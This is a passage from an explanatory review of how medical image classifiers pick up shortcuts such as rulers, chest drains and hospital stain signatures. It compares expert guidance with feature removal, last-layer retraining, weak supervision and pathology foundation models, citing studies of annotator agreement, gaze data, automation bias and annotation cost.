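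One possible reason is that a network can encode a shortcut in a way that no single direction captures. Suppose two activations are always +1 or −1, with the same sign in photographs that contain a ruler and opposite signs in photographs that don't. If each activation averages zero in both groups, h is zero and projection removes nothing. But their product is +1 whenever there is a ruler and −1 otherwise. A final layer that only adds up activations couldn't use this, but a network with several layers remaining could. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports such traces in networks trained on photographs of birds. A detector that used products of activations could still recover the background after projection, and after a more thorough method of linear removal.

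Fel and colleagues propose leaving the shortcut in the activations and penalising its effect on the output during training. As in Rao and colleagues' experiment, the background matched the type of bird in every training photograph. They report that accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background reached its maximum.

A shortcut can also spread through the network before a correction takes effect. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, traced this by running images of birds and cars through a classifier twice, once with a misleading cue, such as the background, and once without it. Then, one layer at a time, they replaced the activations at the cue's location with those from the cue-free image. For example, if removing a ruler from a photograph lowers the cancer score from 10 to 4, and replacing the ruler's activations at an early layer lowers it to 4.6, the replacement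 undoes 90% of the ruler's effect. Replacing them at a late layer might lower the score only to 9.4, undoing 10% of the effect, because other parts of the image's representation now contain information about the ruler.

Wang and Lu found that the effect becomes harder to undo in later layers, and they propose choosing the layer separately for each image. Their test replaces activations only at the cue's original position. The result is therefore a reason to avoid switching off a region late in the network, but it is less relevant to projection, which can act on the whole layer.

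### Switching off features one by one

Projection requires someone to suspect a shortcut first. A sparse autoencoder can list candidates without any labels. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild the classifier's activations as a sum of many parts, of which only a few are active for any image:

a ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, f is how strongly that part is active, and b is a constant. An expert looks at the images in which a part is most active. If they all show rulers, she can have the program subtract f × d for that part whenever it is active. Nothing changes for an image in which f is 0, so this should do less unintended harm to the model than plain projection.

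The main difficulty is the number of parts an expert would have to inspect. *Mammo-SAE* (2025) applies the method to a mammography network, using a collection of about 20,000 images from 5,000 patients. The network's last layer has 2,048 activations, and the autoencoder splits them into 16,384 parts. A radiologist who inspected each part for one minute would need 273 hours. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) describes this kind of inspection as subjective and impractical for thousands of parts.

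Fel and colleagues automated the inspection for chest X-rays instead of asking a clinician. They used an autoencoder to identify misleading parts, then trained the classifier not to rely on them. Here too, they report that accuracy for the worst-performing group reached its maximum. This suggests that an autoencoder can find useful targets, but it doesn't show how well a radiologist would choose them or whether switching them off without further training would be enough.

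Switching off a single part may do very little. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), removing any one of eight selected parts did not change the predicted class of any image. The classifier's evidence was spread over several parts and places. A part in one autoencoder may also be split over several in another trained on the same layer from a different random start, as *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) points out. An expert who switches off one "rulers" part in the first autoencoder might have to find three or four in the second.

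The same happened with an attention head, one of the many sets of attention weights in a transformer, in a chest X-ray model. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) identifies a head that put 34.6% of its attention on written annotations in 62% of the images. Switching it off had no measurable effect on the output for 200 images, nor did it in a second classifier. Other heads may have supplied the same information, or the classifier may never have relied on this one. Either way, an expert who switched it off would have barely changed the model's output.

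### Retraining the last layer

The last layer of most classifiers takes a weighted sum of the features that the earlier layers compute. If those features include both the ruler and the mole's border, developers can keep the earlier layers fixed and learn new weights from a small, balanced set of images. This method is called deep feature reweighting.

At the mole clinic, an expert first notes which photographs contain a ruler. The correction uses 200 photographs, with 50 malignant and 50 benign moles shown with a ruler and 50 of each shown without one. In this set, the presence of a ruler is unrelated to whether a mole is malignant, while the border rule is still right 85% of the time. Before the correction, a ragged mole without a ruler had a cancer score of 0.39, because the missing ruler outweighed the border. With the new weights, the ruler has almost no effect and the same mole scores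 about 0.85.

This is quick, and the expert doesn't have to draw anything. But new weights can't add a feature that the earlier layers never learned. And if every malignant mole had been photographed with a ruler, the balanced set couldn't include any malignant moles without one.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared five correction methods on small datasets with very strong shortcuts. Methods based on explanations, including projection and the direction penalty, generally did better than the two conventional methods, one of which was last-layer retraining. Counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent method. It generates altered versions of training images and adds them to the data to break the link between shortcut and label.

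It was also the only one of the five that didn't need labels showing which examples contain the shortcut. Such labels are often impractical to collect by hand. Delzer and Bender found that an automatic tool for grouping images by their attribution maps worked poorly with complex features and very small groups. *SpurCon* (2026) tries to reduce the work by having an expert label a few examples and a pretrained network predict the remaining labels. It reports better results than earlier methods on three datasets, two of them medical.

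However, labels don't solve the shortage of unusual cases. Delzer and Bender found that this shortage also made the choice of settings unreliable, including which corrected model to keep. If the mole clinic sets aside 100 typical photographs for making these choices, only five will show a malignant mole without a ruler. One more correct diagnosis among those five raises the group's accuracy by 20 percentage points, so chance could easily decide which correction looks best.

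## How reliable is the guidance, and what does it cost?

Two radiologists who outline the same tumour draw different lines, and a training program treats whichever line it receives as correct. In *Multicenter Validation of Foundation Model Adaptation for Automated Pancreatic Tumor Delineation* (Aktas, Tasci and colleagues, 2026), two abdominal radiologists independently outlined pancreatic tumours on 30 CT scans, and their outlines overlapped with an average Dice score of 0.742. One of them outlined 30 scans again after three weeks, and the new outlines overlapped with the old ones with a Dice score of 0.838.

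If two radiologists each outline 100 pixels as tumour and their outlines have a Dice of 0.74, the outlines share 74 pixels, and each contains 26 that the other leaves out. Region supervision with the first radiologist's mask would penalise a model for using the 26 pixels that only the second radiologist marked. Most of the disagreement was close to the edge, with about 92% of the outlines' surfaces within 5 mm of each other. But the edge can be the informative part, as in a spiculated breast mass.

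The best model in the study had an average Dice of 0.703 over 500 scans, almost as high as the agreement between the radiologists. The program helped the model by giving it a point inside each tumour, but it still scored below 0.50 on 15.8% of the scans. On the other scans, one radiologist's outline can't show much more about which model is better, because a lower score may reflect the radiologist's error.

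Agreement is higher for some tumours. *Inter-Observer Reproducibility of [18F]FDG PET/CT Radiomic Features in Primary Breast Carcinoma* reports an average Dice of 0.847 between two observers for 42 breast tumours. The average was 0.902 for tumours larger than 50 cm³ and 0.777 for those smaller than 5 cm³. *A deep learning model based on multiphase DCE-MRI for preoperative prediction* reports 0.91 between two radiologists on breast MRI. The pancreatic tumours averaged about 5 cm across, or roughly 65 cm³ for a sphere, so small size can't explain the low agreement on them. Their blurred boundaries are a more likely reason.

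### Disagreement about signs

Radiologists disagree about signs as well as outlines. Researchers usually measure this with kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

*Interobserver and Intraobserver Agreement of Sonographic BIRADS Lexicon* reports a kappa of 0.33 for the margins of breast masses on ultrasound, the lowest of the six signs it covers. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance. It would be 0.33 (0.20/0.60) if two radiologists named the same margin type for 60% of masses and chance alone would give 40%. Kappa was 0.45 for shape and 0.66 for orientation. Agreement on margins may be better on mammograms, where the earlier studies that Barnett and colleagues cite found 0.48 to 0.65. Agreement can also be worse, as in *Histological Patterns and Mammographic Presentation of Invasive Lobular Carcinoma*, where two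 radiologists gave the same full description of the mammogram in only 33 of 141 cases of a cancer that often forms no distinct mass.

In a concept bottleneck model, such a disagreement can change the diagnosis. In the example with two signs, the model gives a 0.87 probability of cancer when a radiologist sets the spiculated score to 1. The probability drops to 0.25 if a colleague sees no spicules in the same mass and sets the score to 0.

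Training a model on one reader's view is less harmful if the same reader also supplies the signs when the model is in use. Sultan, Bouzghar and colleagues (2015), in *Observer Variability in BI-RADS Ultrasound Features and Its Influence on Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, had one reader describe 264 breast masses three times. Agreement (kappa) was 0.77 between readings a month apart and 0.56 between those three months apart. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on each set of descriptions. Its AUC was between 0.772 and 0.817, with no statistically significant differences.

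Sultan and colleagues explain that retraining lets the classifier weight each sign according to how the reader currently uses it. But each classifier was trained and tested on descriptions from the same reading. A hospital that trains a model on one radiologist's signs and lets another correct them would lose this advantage, and the experiment doesn't show how large the loss would be.

An expert's reasons can also come from outside the image. In the CheXthought collection of spoken chest X-ray readings, Sharma and colleagues found that readers who mentioned the patient's history agreed with the original report more often. The difference was 16.0 percentage points for pneumothorax, which they note is often named or implied in the referral. Among readers of the same image, the average gain over all findings was only 1.4 points. Still, a model that learns from such readings may learn to report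 a disease where the reader saw very little sign of it.

Seniority is an unreliable way to choose the expert. In *Microsaccade Dynamics Enhance Nodule Detection and Discriminate Reader Expertise Levels* (2026), Alexander, Waite and colleagues asked 11 trainee and six fully qualified radiologists to find lung nodules on 148 chest X-rays. Some of the trainees were more accurate than some of the qualified radiologists. A short test on cases with known answers would be a better way to decide whose marks to use.

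### Looking is not recognising

Another problem with gaze data is that a radiologist can look at a tumour without noticing it. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes an early study in which Kundel and Nodine sorted missed lung nodules by how long the radiologist had looked at them. About 30% were search errors, where the radiologist never looked near the nodule. Another 25% were recognition errors, where the radiologist looked at it for less than 600 milliseconds. The remaining 45% were decision errors, where the radiologist looked for longer but still did not report it.

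A gaze heatmap from these readings would therefore mark the area around 70 of every 100 missed nodules, even though the diagnosis in the training data recorded no nodule there. For those scans, the gaze would guide the model better than the diagnosis.

On CT scans, radiologists have far more to search. *Characterizing search, recognition, and decision in the detection of lung nodules* describes 13 radiologists who read 40 lung scans containing 157 artificial nodules, each 5 mm wide. They spent a little over three minutes on each scan, and their gaze came within about 3 cm of only 26.7% of the lung tissue on average. They reported between 47% and 82% of the nodules in the area they had searched, depending on the radiologist. Some of the nodules they missed there may have been too far from the centre of gaze to see clearly, since 3 cm is a generous limit for a 5 mm nodule.

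*Error and discrepancy in radiology* recounts a better-known experiment in which researchers inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into a lung scan. Of 24 radiologists searching for nodules, 20 didn't report the gorilla. The eye tracker showed that 12 of those 20 had looked directly at it, so distance from their gaze can't explain why they didn't report it.

The eyes may react to a nodule that the radiologist doesn't report. DiGirolamo, Sorcini and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Conscious Detection of "Missed" Lung Nodules by Radiologists*, tested six radiologists, who missed 59% of the small nodules on average. The radiologists' gaze stayed on the missed nodules for 228 milliseconds, compared with 175 on normal tissue, and their pupils were larger. Six people without medical training showed no such difference. According to Popular Science, DiGirolamo plans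 to train AI models on these signals. The 53-millisecond difference is small, however. A tracker that takes 60 samples a second would record about 14 on a missed nodule and 11 on normal tissue, which is a weak basis for marking any single spot.

Very small eye movements called microsaccades may be more informative. Alexander and colleagues found that readers in their study made more microsaccades per fixation on a nodule than elsewhere, but only when they then identified the nodule correctly. Recording these movements required a tracker that took 500 samples a second and a chin and forehead rest, so this signal would be hard to collect in an ordinary reading room.

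In GazeXPErT, Wu, Beckmann and colleagues counted a lesion only once the reader had accepted it, not when the reader had merely looked at it. Readers had separate keys for "certain" and "uncertain", so a model could also be trained on their doubts, for example about a small lymph node.

### When the guidance is wrong

The strongest evidence on wrong guidance comes from the control experiments with arbitrary masks and shuffled maps. Arbitrary masks removed most of the gradient penalty's benefit in Friedrich and colleagues' digit test. With shuffled maps, Wang, Uddin and Santosh's brain MRI network was five points less accurate than with no guidance. Wrong guidance can therefore be useless or worse than none. But random masks don't closely resemble a radiologist's mistakes, because a radiologist is more likely to outline a cyst that looks like a tumour, or miss a tumour's faint edge, than to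 mark an arbitrary patch of background.

Scattered mistakes should do less damage than shared ones. In the model with one lesion feature and one ruler feature, correctly marking the ruler as irrelevant gave a penalty of 2.56 when the model relied mostly on the ruler and 0.03 when it relied mostly on the lesion. If the expert marks the lesion as irrelevant by mistake, the penalties are 0.64 and 2.56. With one wrong mark in five, they average 2.18 and 0.53, so training still favours the version that relies on the lesion. It would favour the other version only if more than 57% of the marks were wrong. But even one wrong mark in five raises the penalty for relying on the lesion about twentyfold, which could push training away from both features. Collecting more marks doesn't help if every expert overlooks the same biopsy clip.

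Incomplete marks are common in practice because they save time. In *ReXGroundingCT*, Baharoon, Luo and colleagues (2025) present a public collection of chest CT scans with outlines linked to phrases from the radiology reports. They told annotators to outline at most three examples of each finding in the training scans. If a scan shows ten nodules, region supervision with these outlines would treat at least seven real nodules as irrelevant. The annotators also could not locate 449 (5%) of the 8,965 findings in the lungs and their lining, for example when the report described a small nodule that they couldn't see.

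Schramowski and colleagues' definition of explanatory interactive learning requires the user's feedback to be slightly better than the model's output, though not necessarily optimal (quoted in Pfeuffer, Baum and colleagues, 2023, *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*). A radiologist who marks the wrong area of a scan doesn't meet this condition.

Most tests of guidance leave such mistakes out because no expert takes part. Eight studies used simulated experts, existing annotations, or shortcuts whose position or presence the researchers already knew (Ross et al.; Viviano et al.; Friedrich et al.; Rao et al.; Popordanoska et al.; Koh et al.; Pahde et al.; Wang, Uddin and Santosh). Their guidance never depended on a doctor judging the model's explanations case by case. Tests with simulated experts don't account for fatigue, changes of mind or the cost of an expert's time.

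Real experts took part in other studies, but often in a limited way. Barnett and colleagues' radiologist marked 30 images in advance, and the plant expert in the sugar beet experiment gave one rule for all the images. Pfeuffer and colleagues came closer to the full loop, working with radiologists and lung specialists at a university hospital through three cycles of developing a model for viral pneumonia. They present this as an illustration of the process, so it is better evidence that clinicians can take part than that their corrections are reliable.

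### Do doctors notice the model's mistakes?

The loop also depends on the expert noticing that something is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement would have been better. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with a suggested BI-RADS category that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7% of the mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

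Explanations did little to prevent this in another experiment from the same year. Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from case descriptions that included chest X-rays. Without a model, their accuracy was 73.0%. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 percentage points. When the clinicians also saw image explanations, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the 73.0% baseline, and the improvement over advice alone was not statistically significant. Most of the clinicians were not specialists in reading images, so radiologists might do better. But explanations also helped only a little in Adebayo and colleagues' study of dog breeds.

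Marks on the image also change where a radiologist looks. *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms*, from the Radiological Society of North America, reports that radiologists were more accurate with AI support and focused more on suspicious areas. This helps when the model has marked the right area, but it could be harmful when the cancer is somewhere else.

To study this, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, tracked the eyes of three radiologists reading 180 chest X-rays with imperfect boxes. The boxes had 80% sensitivity and specificity, so about 24 lesions in the 120 X-rays that showed a nodule or mass had no box, and about 12 of the 60 clear X-rays had a false one. Measuring automation bias requires errors like these, but three readers are too few to show how common it is. Automation bias also affects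 training, because if a radiologist accepts a wrong explanation, the program adds the scan to the training data as a case that the model got right for the right reasons.

### What one mark costs

Published annotation times differ by a factor of several hundred, mainly because the units are different.

| Source | Reported time | What the time covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wu, Beckmann and colleagues | Median of 0.81 seconds per lesion | Accepting a box that a program proposed around a bright spot on PET/CT |
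| Sharma and colleagues | Median of 5.3 minutes per reading | Explaining one chest X-ray aloud while tracing the relevant areas with a cursor |
| Isensee and colleagues | Average of 635 seconds per tumour | Outlining a tumour by hand in three dimensions for radiotherapy |
| Baharoon and colleagues | Over a year for 16,301 marks | Outlining findings in three dimensions and linking them to phrases in a report |

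The figure of 0.81 seconds excludes the time readers spent searching for lesions. The program drew the box and copied it to neighbouring slices, and readers changed only about 19% of the boxes they accepted. A whole scan took 259 seconds on average. Wu, Beckmann and colleagues collected about 49 hours of usable gaze data and recorded 9,030 approaches to a lesion. If each approach was to a different lesion, readers spent about 20 seconds per lesion, some 24 times as long as the 0.81 seconds. The method also depends on tumours being bright on PET, so a faint tumour on an ordinary CT scan would need more work.

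A CheXthought reading contains much more than a box. The median reading had 117 words as well as the cursor trace, and the time ranged from 4.8 minutes for normal X-rays to 6.6 for an enlarged area around the heart. At an average of 6.9 minutes, the 103,592 readings took about 12,000 hours, or six years of full-time work for one person. Part of that time went into repeat readings, since between two and 36 people read each image. The repeat readings show where experts disagree, and Sharma and colleagues used them to train a model that predicts disagreement from the image.

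The figure of a year's work for ReXGroundingCT comes from ICT&health, a Dutch health technology publication. It is calendar time for a team of annotators, medical students and radiologists, so it can't be converted into minutes per mark. The 16,301 marks cover 8,028 findings in 3,142 scans. Board-certified radiologists outlined all the findings in the 150 validation and test scans. Professional annotators outlined the findings in 1,400 training scans, and radiologists reviewed the outlines and corrected them where necessary. Medical students outlined the findings in the other 1,592 training scans, working independently once their supervisors considered them good enough. In large datasets, "expert guidance" often means work by trained annotators under some degree of expert supervision.

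Even with this much work, models outline the findings poorly. *Instance-Guided Report Anchoring for Text-Free 3D Abnormality Segmentation in Chest CT* (2026) compares several methods on ReXGroundingCT's validation scans and reports a best Dice of 0.31. This test is harder than the one on pancreatic tumours because the model had to find many kinds of abnormality without a point to start from.

Guidance can also come from marks that radiologists already make, which takes no extra time from them. While reading a scan, they often draw a line across a lesion to measure it, and the hospital's software saves the line. *Scaling 3D Visual Grounding in Abdominal CT* (2026) uses a language model to match such marks with sentences in the report, and a segmentation model to turn each mark into a three-dimensional mask. The model trained on these masks performed well on abdominal findings in cancer and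 emergency patients. However, the masks cover only what a radiologist chose to mark, and they include the segmentation model's mistakes.

### Marks or more diagnoses?

The film review study by Zaidan and colleagues is still the clearest comparison of highlighted reasons with extra labels for the same amount of annotator time, and it found a slight advantage for highlighted reasons. The tumour studies by Barnett, Caragliano and Wang, each with colleagues, compared training with and without expert marks on the same scans, so they measured what the marks add without counting the time experts spend making them.

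A fair comparison would weigh outlines against the extra cases a specialist could read in the same time. Outlining 30 tumours by hand takes roughly 5.3 hours, at 635 seconds each. In that time, a specialist could read about 74 whole-body PET/CT scans, at 259 seconds each. Adding 74 cases to the Rome study's 64 patients would have more than doubled the data and might well have helped more than outlines did, though adding them to a collection of 20,000 would make almost no difference. The new diagnoses may not need a radiologist, because the biopsy result is often already in the patient's record.

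If the problem is a shortcut, most of the new cases will contain it too. In the mole clinic, only one photograph in ten shows a malignant mole without a ruler or a benign one with a ruler. Among 74 new photographs, about seven would help the model to separate the ruler from the disease, whereas a mark on the ruler is useful in any photograph that contains one. It would be even cheaper for the clinic to have someone with no medical training note which photographs contain a ruler. At perhaps two seconds each, that person could get through more than 9,000 in the same 5.3 hours. About 900 would be the unusual cases, enough to build the balanced set for retraining the last layer. This works only after somebody has recognised the ruler as a problem, which may take an expert a few minutes or, as with the chest drains, require a careful look through the model's errors.

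## When does a model do better choosing its own features?

Experts know only some of the features that predict a disease, which is a stronger reason than the effort of marking to spend their time on more cases instead. A mask or a list of signs passes on their mistakes as well as their knowledge, and can stop a model from using features they have overlooked. Varied data can also rule out shortcuts without expert marking, because habits differ between hospitals more than diseases do. If the mole clinic pools its photographs with an equal number from the second clinic, the ruler rule is right for only 70% of them while the border rule is still right for 85%, so training now favours the border.

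### Learning from diagnoses alone

*Clinical-grade computational pathology using weakly supervised deep learning on whole slide images* (Campanella, Hanna and colleagues, 2019) tested this idea on 44,732 microscope slides from 15,187 patients. The researchers took the diagnoses from hospital records and drew no outlines around tumours. More than 800 outside institutions in 45 countries supplied 17,661 of the slides. The researchers kept slides with air bubbles, folds and blurred areas, and removed fewer than ten because of heavy pen marks.

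Their program cut each slide into small tiles. In a healthy slide every tile is healthy, and in a slide with cancer at least one tile must show it, but the diagnosis doesn't specify which. Multiple instance learning handles this by scoring all the tiles and training on the highest score. Suppose a slide has three tiles with cancer scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. If the patient has cancer, the loss is 0.36 and training raises the 0.7. If the slide is healthy, the loss is 1.20 and training lowers it. Air bubbles also appear in healthy slides, so if the network mistakes them for cancer, training soon lowers their score. Training doesn't correct the network in this way for a pattern that appears only alongside cancer, whether that pattern is a malignant gland or a shortcut.

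On held-out slides the AUC was 0.991 for prostate cancer, 0.988 for a common skin cancer and 0.966 for breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. Some of the prostate cancers filled less than 1% of the tissue. However, Campanella and colleagues estimate that the method generally needs at least 10,000 slides to perform well.

Campanella and colleagues also compared their lymph node model, trained on diagnoses alone, with one trained on experts' pixel-level marks on 270 slides from a public collection. The model trained with marks had an AUC of 0.930 on test slides from that collection and 0.727 on slides from their hospital in New York. The AUC of the model trained on diagnoses fell about a third as much, from 0.965 on the New York slides to 0.899 on the public ones.

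The experiment shows that thousands of varied diagnoses can train a better model than careful marks on a few hundred slides. It doesn't show that the marks did any harm. The New York model had roughly 25 times as many training slides, some of them from other hospitals, and Campanella and colleagues blame the other model's failure on its small, tidy dataset. The marks also served as labels for individual tiles, which is different from penalising a model for relying on areas outside the marks.

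Pathology foundation models reduce the need for labels further, because the first stage of their training uses no diagnoses or marks. These large networks turn an image of tissue into a list of numbers, which a much smaller model can then use for a particular task. According to *Domain Generalization of Histopathology Foundation Models in Multicenter, Multi-Scanner Cohorts*, developers train them on thousands to millions of slides, and the largest have up to a billion weights.

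Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens tested 20 such models on tiles of lymph node tissue in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (2026). They classified each tile as tumour or normal by a vote among the tiles whose lists of numbers were most similar to its own. Balanced accuracy was between 0.93 and 0.99 without further training of the networks.

Foundation models also help with tasks for which an expert would hardly know what to mark. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026) includes a test of predicting gene activity from the appearance of tissue. The correlation between predicted and measured activity averaged about 0.40 for ten existing models. That is far from perfect, but a pathologist couldn't outline the pixels that reveal a gene's activity.

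### Features that experts had not listed

Since the 1920s, pathologists have graded breast cancer by a few features of the cancer cells. In *Systematic Analysis of Breast Cancer Morphology Uncovers Stromal Features Associated with Survival* (2011), Beck, Sangoi and colleagues had a program measure 6,642 features instead, including many in the stroma, the connective tissue around the cancer cells. They trained a model to predict five-year survival using samples from 248 Dutch patients, then tested it on 286 patients in Vancouver.

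Eleven features stayed predictive when the researchers repeatedly resampled the Dutch data. Eight described the cancer cells and three the stroma. One of the three measured how much the stroma's brightness varied between neighbouring areas, and patients lived longer when stroma and cancer cells formed large separate regions. A model with only the three stromal features separated high-risk from low-risk patients in Vancouver with a P value of 0.004, compared with 0.02 for a model with the eight cell features. Beck and colleagues conclude that the stromal features predict survival better. The difference between two P values only weakly supports this conclusion, but the stroma clearly contained information that the grading system left out.

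A tumour mask would have excluded this information only if the expert had drawn it tightly. The samples were tissue cores 0.6 mm wide, taken almost entirely from inside tumours, so a loose outline around the whole tumour would have kept the stroma. A mask of only the cancer cells would have removed it, as would a concept bottleneck built from the usual grading signs.

A pathologist helped to find these features by labelling small areas in 158 images as stroma or as the tissue that contains the cancer cells. The program learned from these labels to separate the two before measuring them. The pathologist did not decide which parts of the image mattered. When Beck and colleagues left out the labelled images from Vancouver, the model's predictions of survival there were no longer statistically significant. Labelling enough images for a new hospital would take about an hour.

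In 2021, Pierson and colleagues found a similar gap outside tumour detection, in how radiologists grade knee arthritis. The standard grade is based on decades-old work on white British patients. The researchers trained a network on about 25,000 X-rays to predict how much pain patients reported, rather than to reproduce the grade. On X-rays of new patients, the network's predictions explained 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade.

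Black patients reported worse pain than other patients, by 10.6 points on a questionnaire. Adjusting for the grade reduced the gap only to 9.7 points, while adjusting for the network's prediction reduced it to 6.1. The X-rays therefore contained signs of painful damage that the grade missed. Someone relying on the grade alone could attribute too much of the extra pain to causes outside the knee, such as stress. The grade and the other features that radiologists commonly measure accounted for 73% of the variation in the network's predictions, so a concept bottleneck limited to those features would probably have lost some of the new information.

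The network could find it because its labels came from patients. If it had been trained on radiologists' grades, it would have missed what radiologists miss. For tumours, biopsy results or later survival can serve as the labels instead. The network also reduced the racial gap more when its training data was varied. With varied training sets, the reduction was 4.9 times as large as the grade's, compared with 2.3 times for a training set of the same size with no Black patients.

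Pierson and colleagues could not determine which features the network had used. They checked for image artefacts and patterns specific to one recruitment site and found no evidence of either. Such checks are essential because an unexplained gain in accuracy could come from a new medical sign or a shortcut.

### Foundation models still recognise the hospital

Training on millions of images has not removed this danger. The first stage of training rewards a network for capturing whatever recurs in the images, including the effects of a laboratory's stain or scanner, which appear in thousands of them. In Grisi and colleagues' test, the 20 models that recognised tumours so well also identified the hospital with a balanced accuracy of 0.91 to 1.00.

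A model can encode which hospital an image came from without using that information in a diagnosis. Grisi and colleagues therefore measured whether tissue type or hospital has the stronger influence on which tiles a model treats as similar. For each tile, they found the five most similar tiles with the same tissue type from other hospitals, and the five most similar with the other tissue type from the same hospital. They turned the two average distances into a margin between −1 and 1. The margin is positive if, for example, a tumour tile is closer to tumour tiles from other hospitals than to healthy tiles from its own. The table shows six of the models. The last, DINOv2-B, was trained on ordinary photographs and served as a control.

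| Model | Accuracy, tumour or normal | Accuracy, hospital | Median margin | Tiles with no positive margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virchow2 | 0.988 | 0.957 | 0.20 | 12.9% |
| GenBio-PathFM | 0.983 | 0.927 | 0.19 | 9.2% |
| UNI2-h | 0.986 | 0.986 | 0.04 | 37.0% |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.954 | 0.999 | −0.21 | 93.2% |
| Hibou-L | 0.971 | 1.000 | −0.44 | 99.3% |
| DINOv2-B | 0.919 | 0.912 | 0.05 | 34.5% |

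With Hibou-L, the hospital mattered more than the tissue for nearly every tile. Accuracy on the tumour task would not have revealed this, because Hibou-L recognised tumours almost as well as Virchow2. The control had a higher median margin than 11 of the 20 pathology models, although it recognised tumours less well. On two other collections the typical tile had a higher margin, but every model still had a group of tiles for which the hospital mattered more. Models with higher margins lost less accuracy when the researchers trained small classifiers on data that contained a shortcut.

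The hospital signal also affects errors. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) classified tissue by cancer type, again by a vote among similar images. When the vote was wrong, they checked which hospitals the misleading images came from. If the hospital had no influence, one in five should have come from the same hospital as the image being classified. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading images did.

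*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) introduced a larger benchmark, which covers 34 medical centres. The version that *Nature Communications* published in June 2026 reports weaknesses in all 20 models. *Hospital "Fingerprint" Helps AI Identify Misdiagnoses in Cancer Tissue* (analytica-world) describes a model that classified a clearly malignant sample as healthy because the hospital it came from had sent almost only healthy samples for training.

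These results weaken the argument from pooled data. Pooling makes the shortcut less useful, but a network that can tell the two mole clinics apart could still benefit from it by using the ruler at the first and the border at the second. It would then be right for 87.5% of the pooled photographs instead of 85%.

### Remedies that need no marks

The simplest remedy is to train on data from more hospitals. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites a correlation of 0.69 between the amount of training data and robustness in Kömen and colleagues' benchmark, so more data helps, though no model was fully robust. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* compares seven networks on 14 types of soft tissue tumour. Foundation models did better than older networks, but even the best lost 6–10% of their accuracy on slides stained at other institutions. Adding a small number of those slides to the classifier's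 training data substantially reduced this loss.

Adding scans from more hospitals helps only if those hospitals have different practices. X-rays from another fifty hospitals would still link chest drains with pneumothorax, and mammograms might still link biopsy clips with cancer. For shortcuts like these, someone has to mark the object, record which images contain it, or find enough cases where the object and the disease don't appear together.

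Balancing the data deals with such a link directly. At the mole clinic, the program could give nine times the weight in the loss to each of the 50 malignant moles without a ruler and each of the 50 benign moles with one. The ruler would then be equally common in both classes, and the ruler rule would be right only half the time. However, 100 of the 1,000 photographs would determine half of the loss, so any oddity in them would also count nine times.

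Balancing the training data by hospital takes less work than balancing it by whether an image contains a ruler, because the records already include the hospital's name. It can also make a considerable difference. Zech and colleagues' pneumonia network did clearly better at an outside hospital when the two training hospitals had equal rates of disease.

Developers can also make the network itself less sensitive to stains and scanners. Filiot and colleagues fine-tuned ten pathology foundation models to do this, which raised their average score on Kömen and colleagues' robustness index from 0.72 to 0.87, where 1 is best. Before fine-tuning, the main groups in Phikon-v2's representation of lymph node tissue matched the hospital the tissue came from and had no relation to cancer. Afterwards, the groups matched whether the tissue had cancer and had almost no relation to the hospital, even though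 none of the five hospitals had contributed to the fine-tuning.

Performance on other tasks mostly improved too, whereas region supervision often improved the maps but left the diagnoses unchanged or worse. However, Filiot and colleagues work for the company that developed the method. The original Phikon also still scored only 0.24 on the lymph node slides after the treatment. Kömen and colleagues also tried to repair the models' output by standardising stain colours and correcting for differences between hospitals. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* reports that even combining the two did not eliminate the loss of accuracy between centres.

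Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, reduced dataset-specific signals by training a small add-on to a foundation model on strongly altered images. When a program changes the colours of training images at random but keeps their labels, the network learns to rely less on colour. Nobody has to mark the scans, but the method still uses expert knowledge, because somebody has decided that the exact shade of a stain is irrelevant to the diagnosis. Where colour is a sign of disease, changing it would remove useful evidence.

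Testing a model on outside data shows whether it needs fixing. Campanella and colleagues rescanned 1,274 of their prostate slides on another manufacturer's machine, and the AUC fell by three percentage points. It fell by six points on 12,727 slides from other institutions, mainly because of more false alarms, although these slides were also harder because doctors had sent them in for a second opinion. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a test of a commercial model on 30,724 Norwegian breast screening examinations, where its AUC was 0.93. This is good evidence that the model works in Norway, whichever features it uses.

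Few studies directly compare these remedies with expert guidance. Campanella and colleagues' result favours varied data over marks when there is vastly more of it. By contrast, in Delzer and Bender's comparison on small datasets with strong shortcuts, methods based on explanations generally did better than retraining the last layer on balanced data. The two results are compatible, because a small dataset may not contain enough unusual cases to balance. A fairer test would give each approach the same budget and compare the resulting models at a hospital that had contributed no data.

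### What the mammography trial tested

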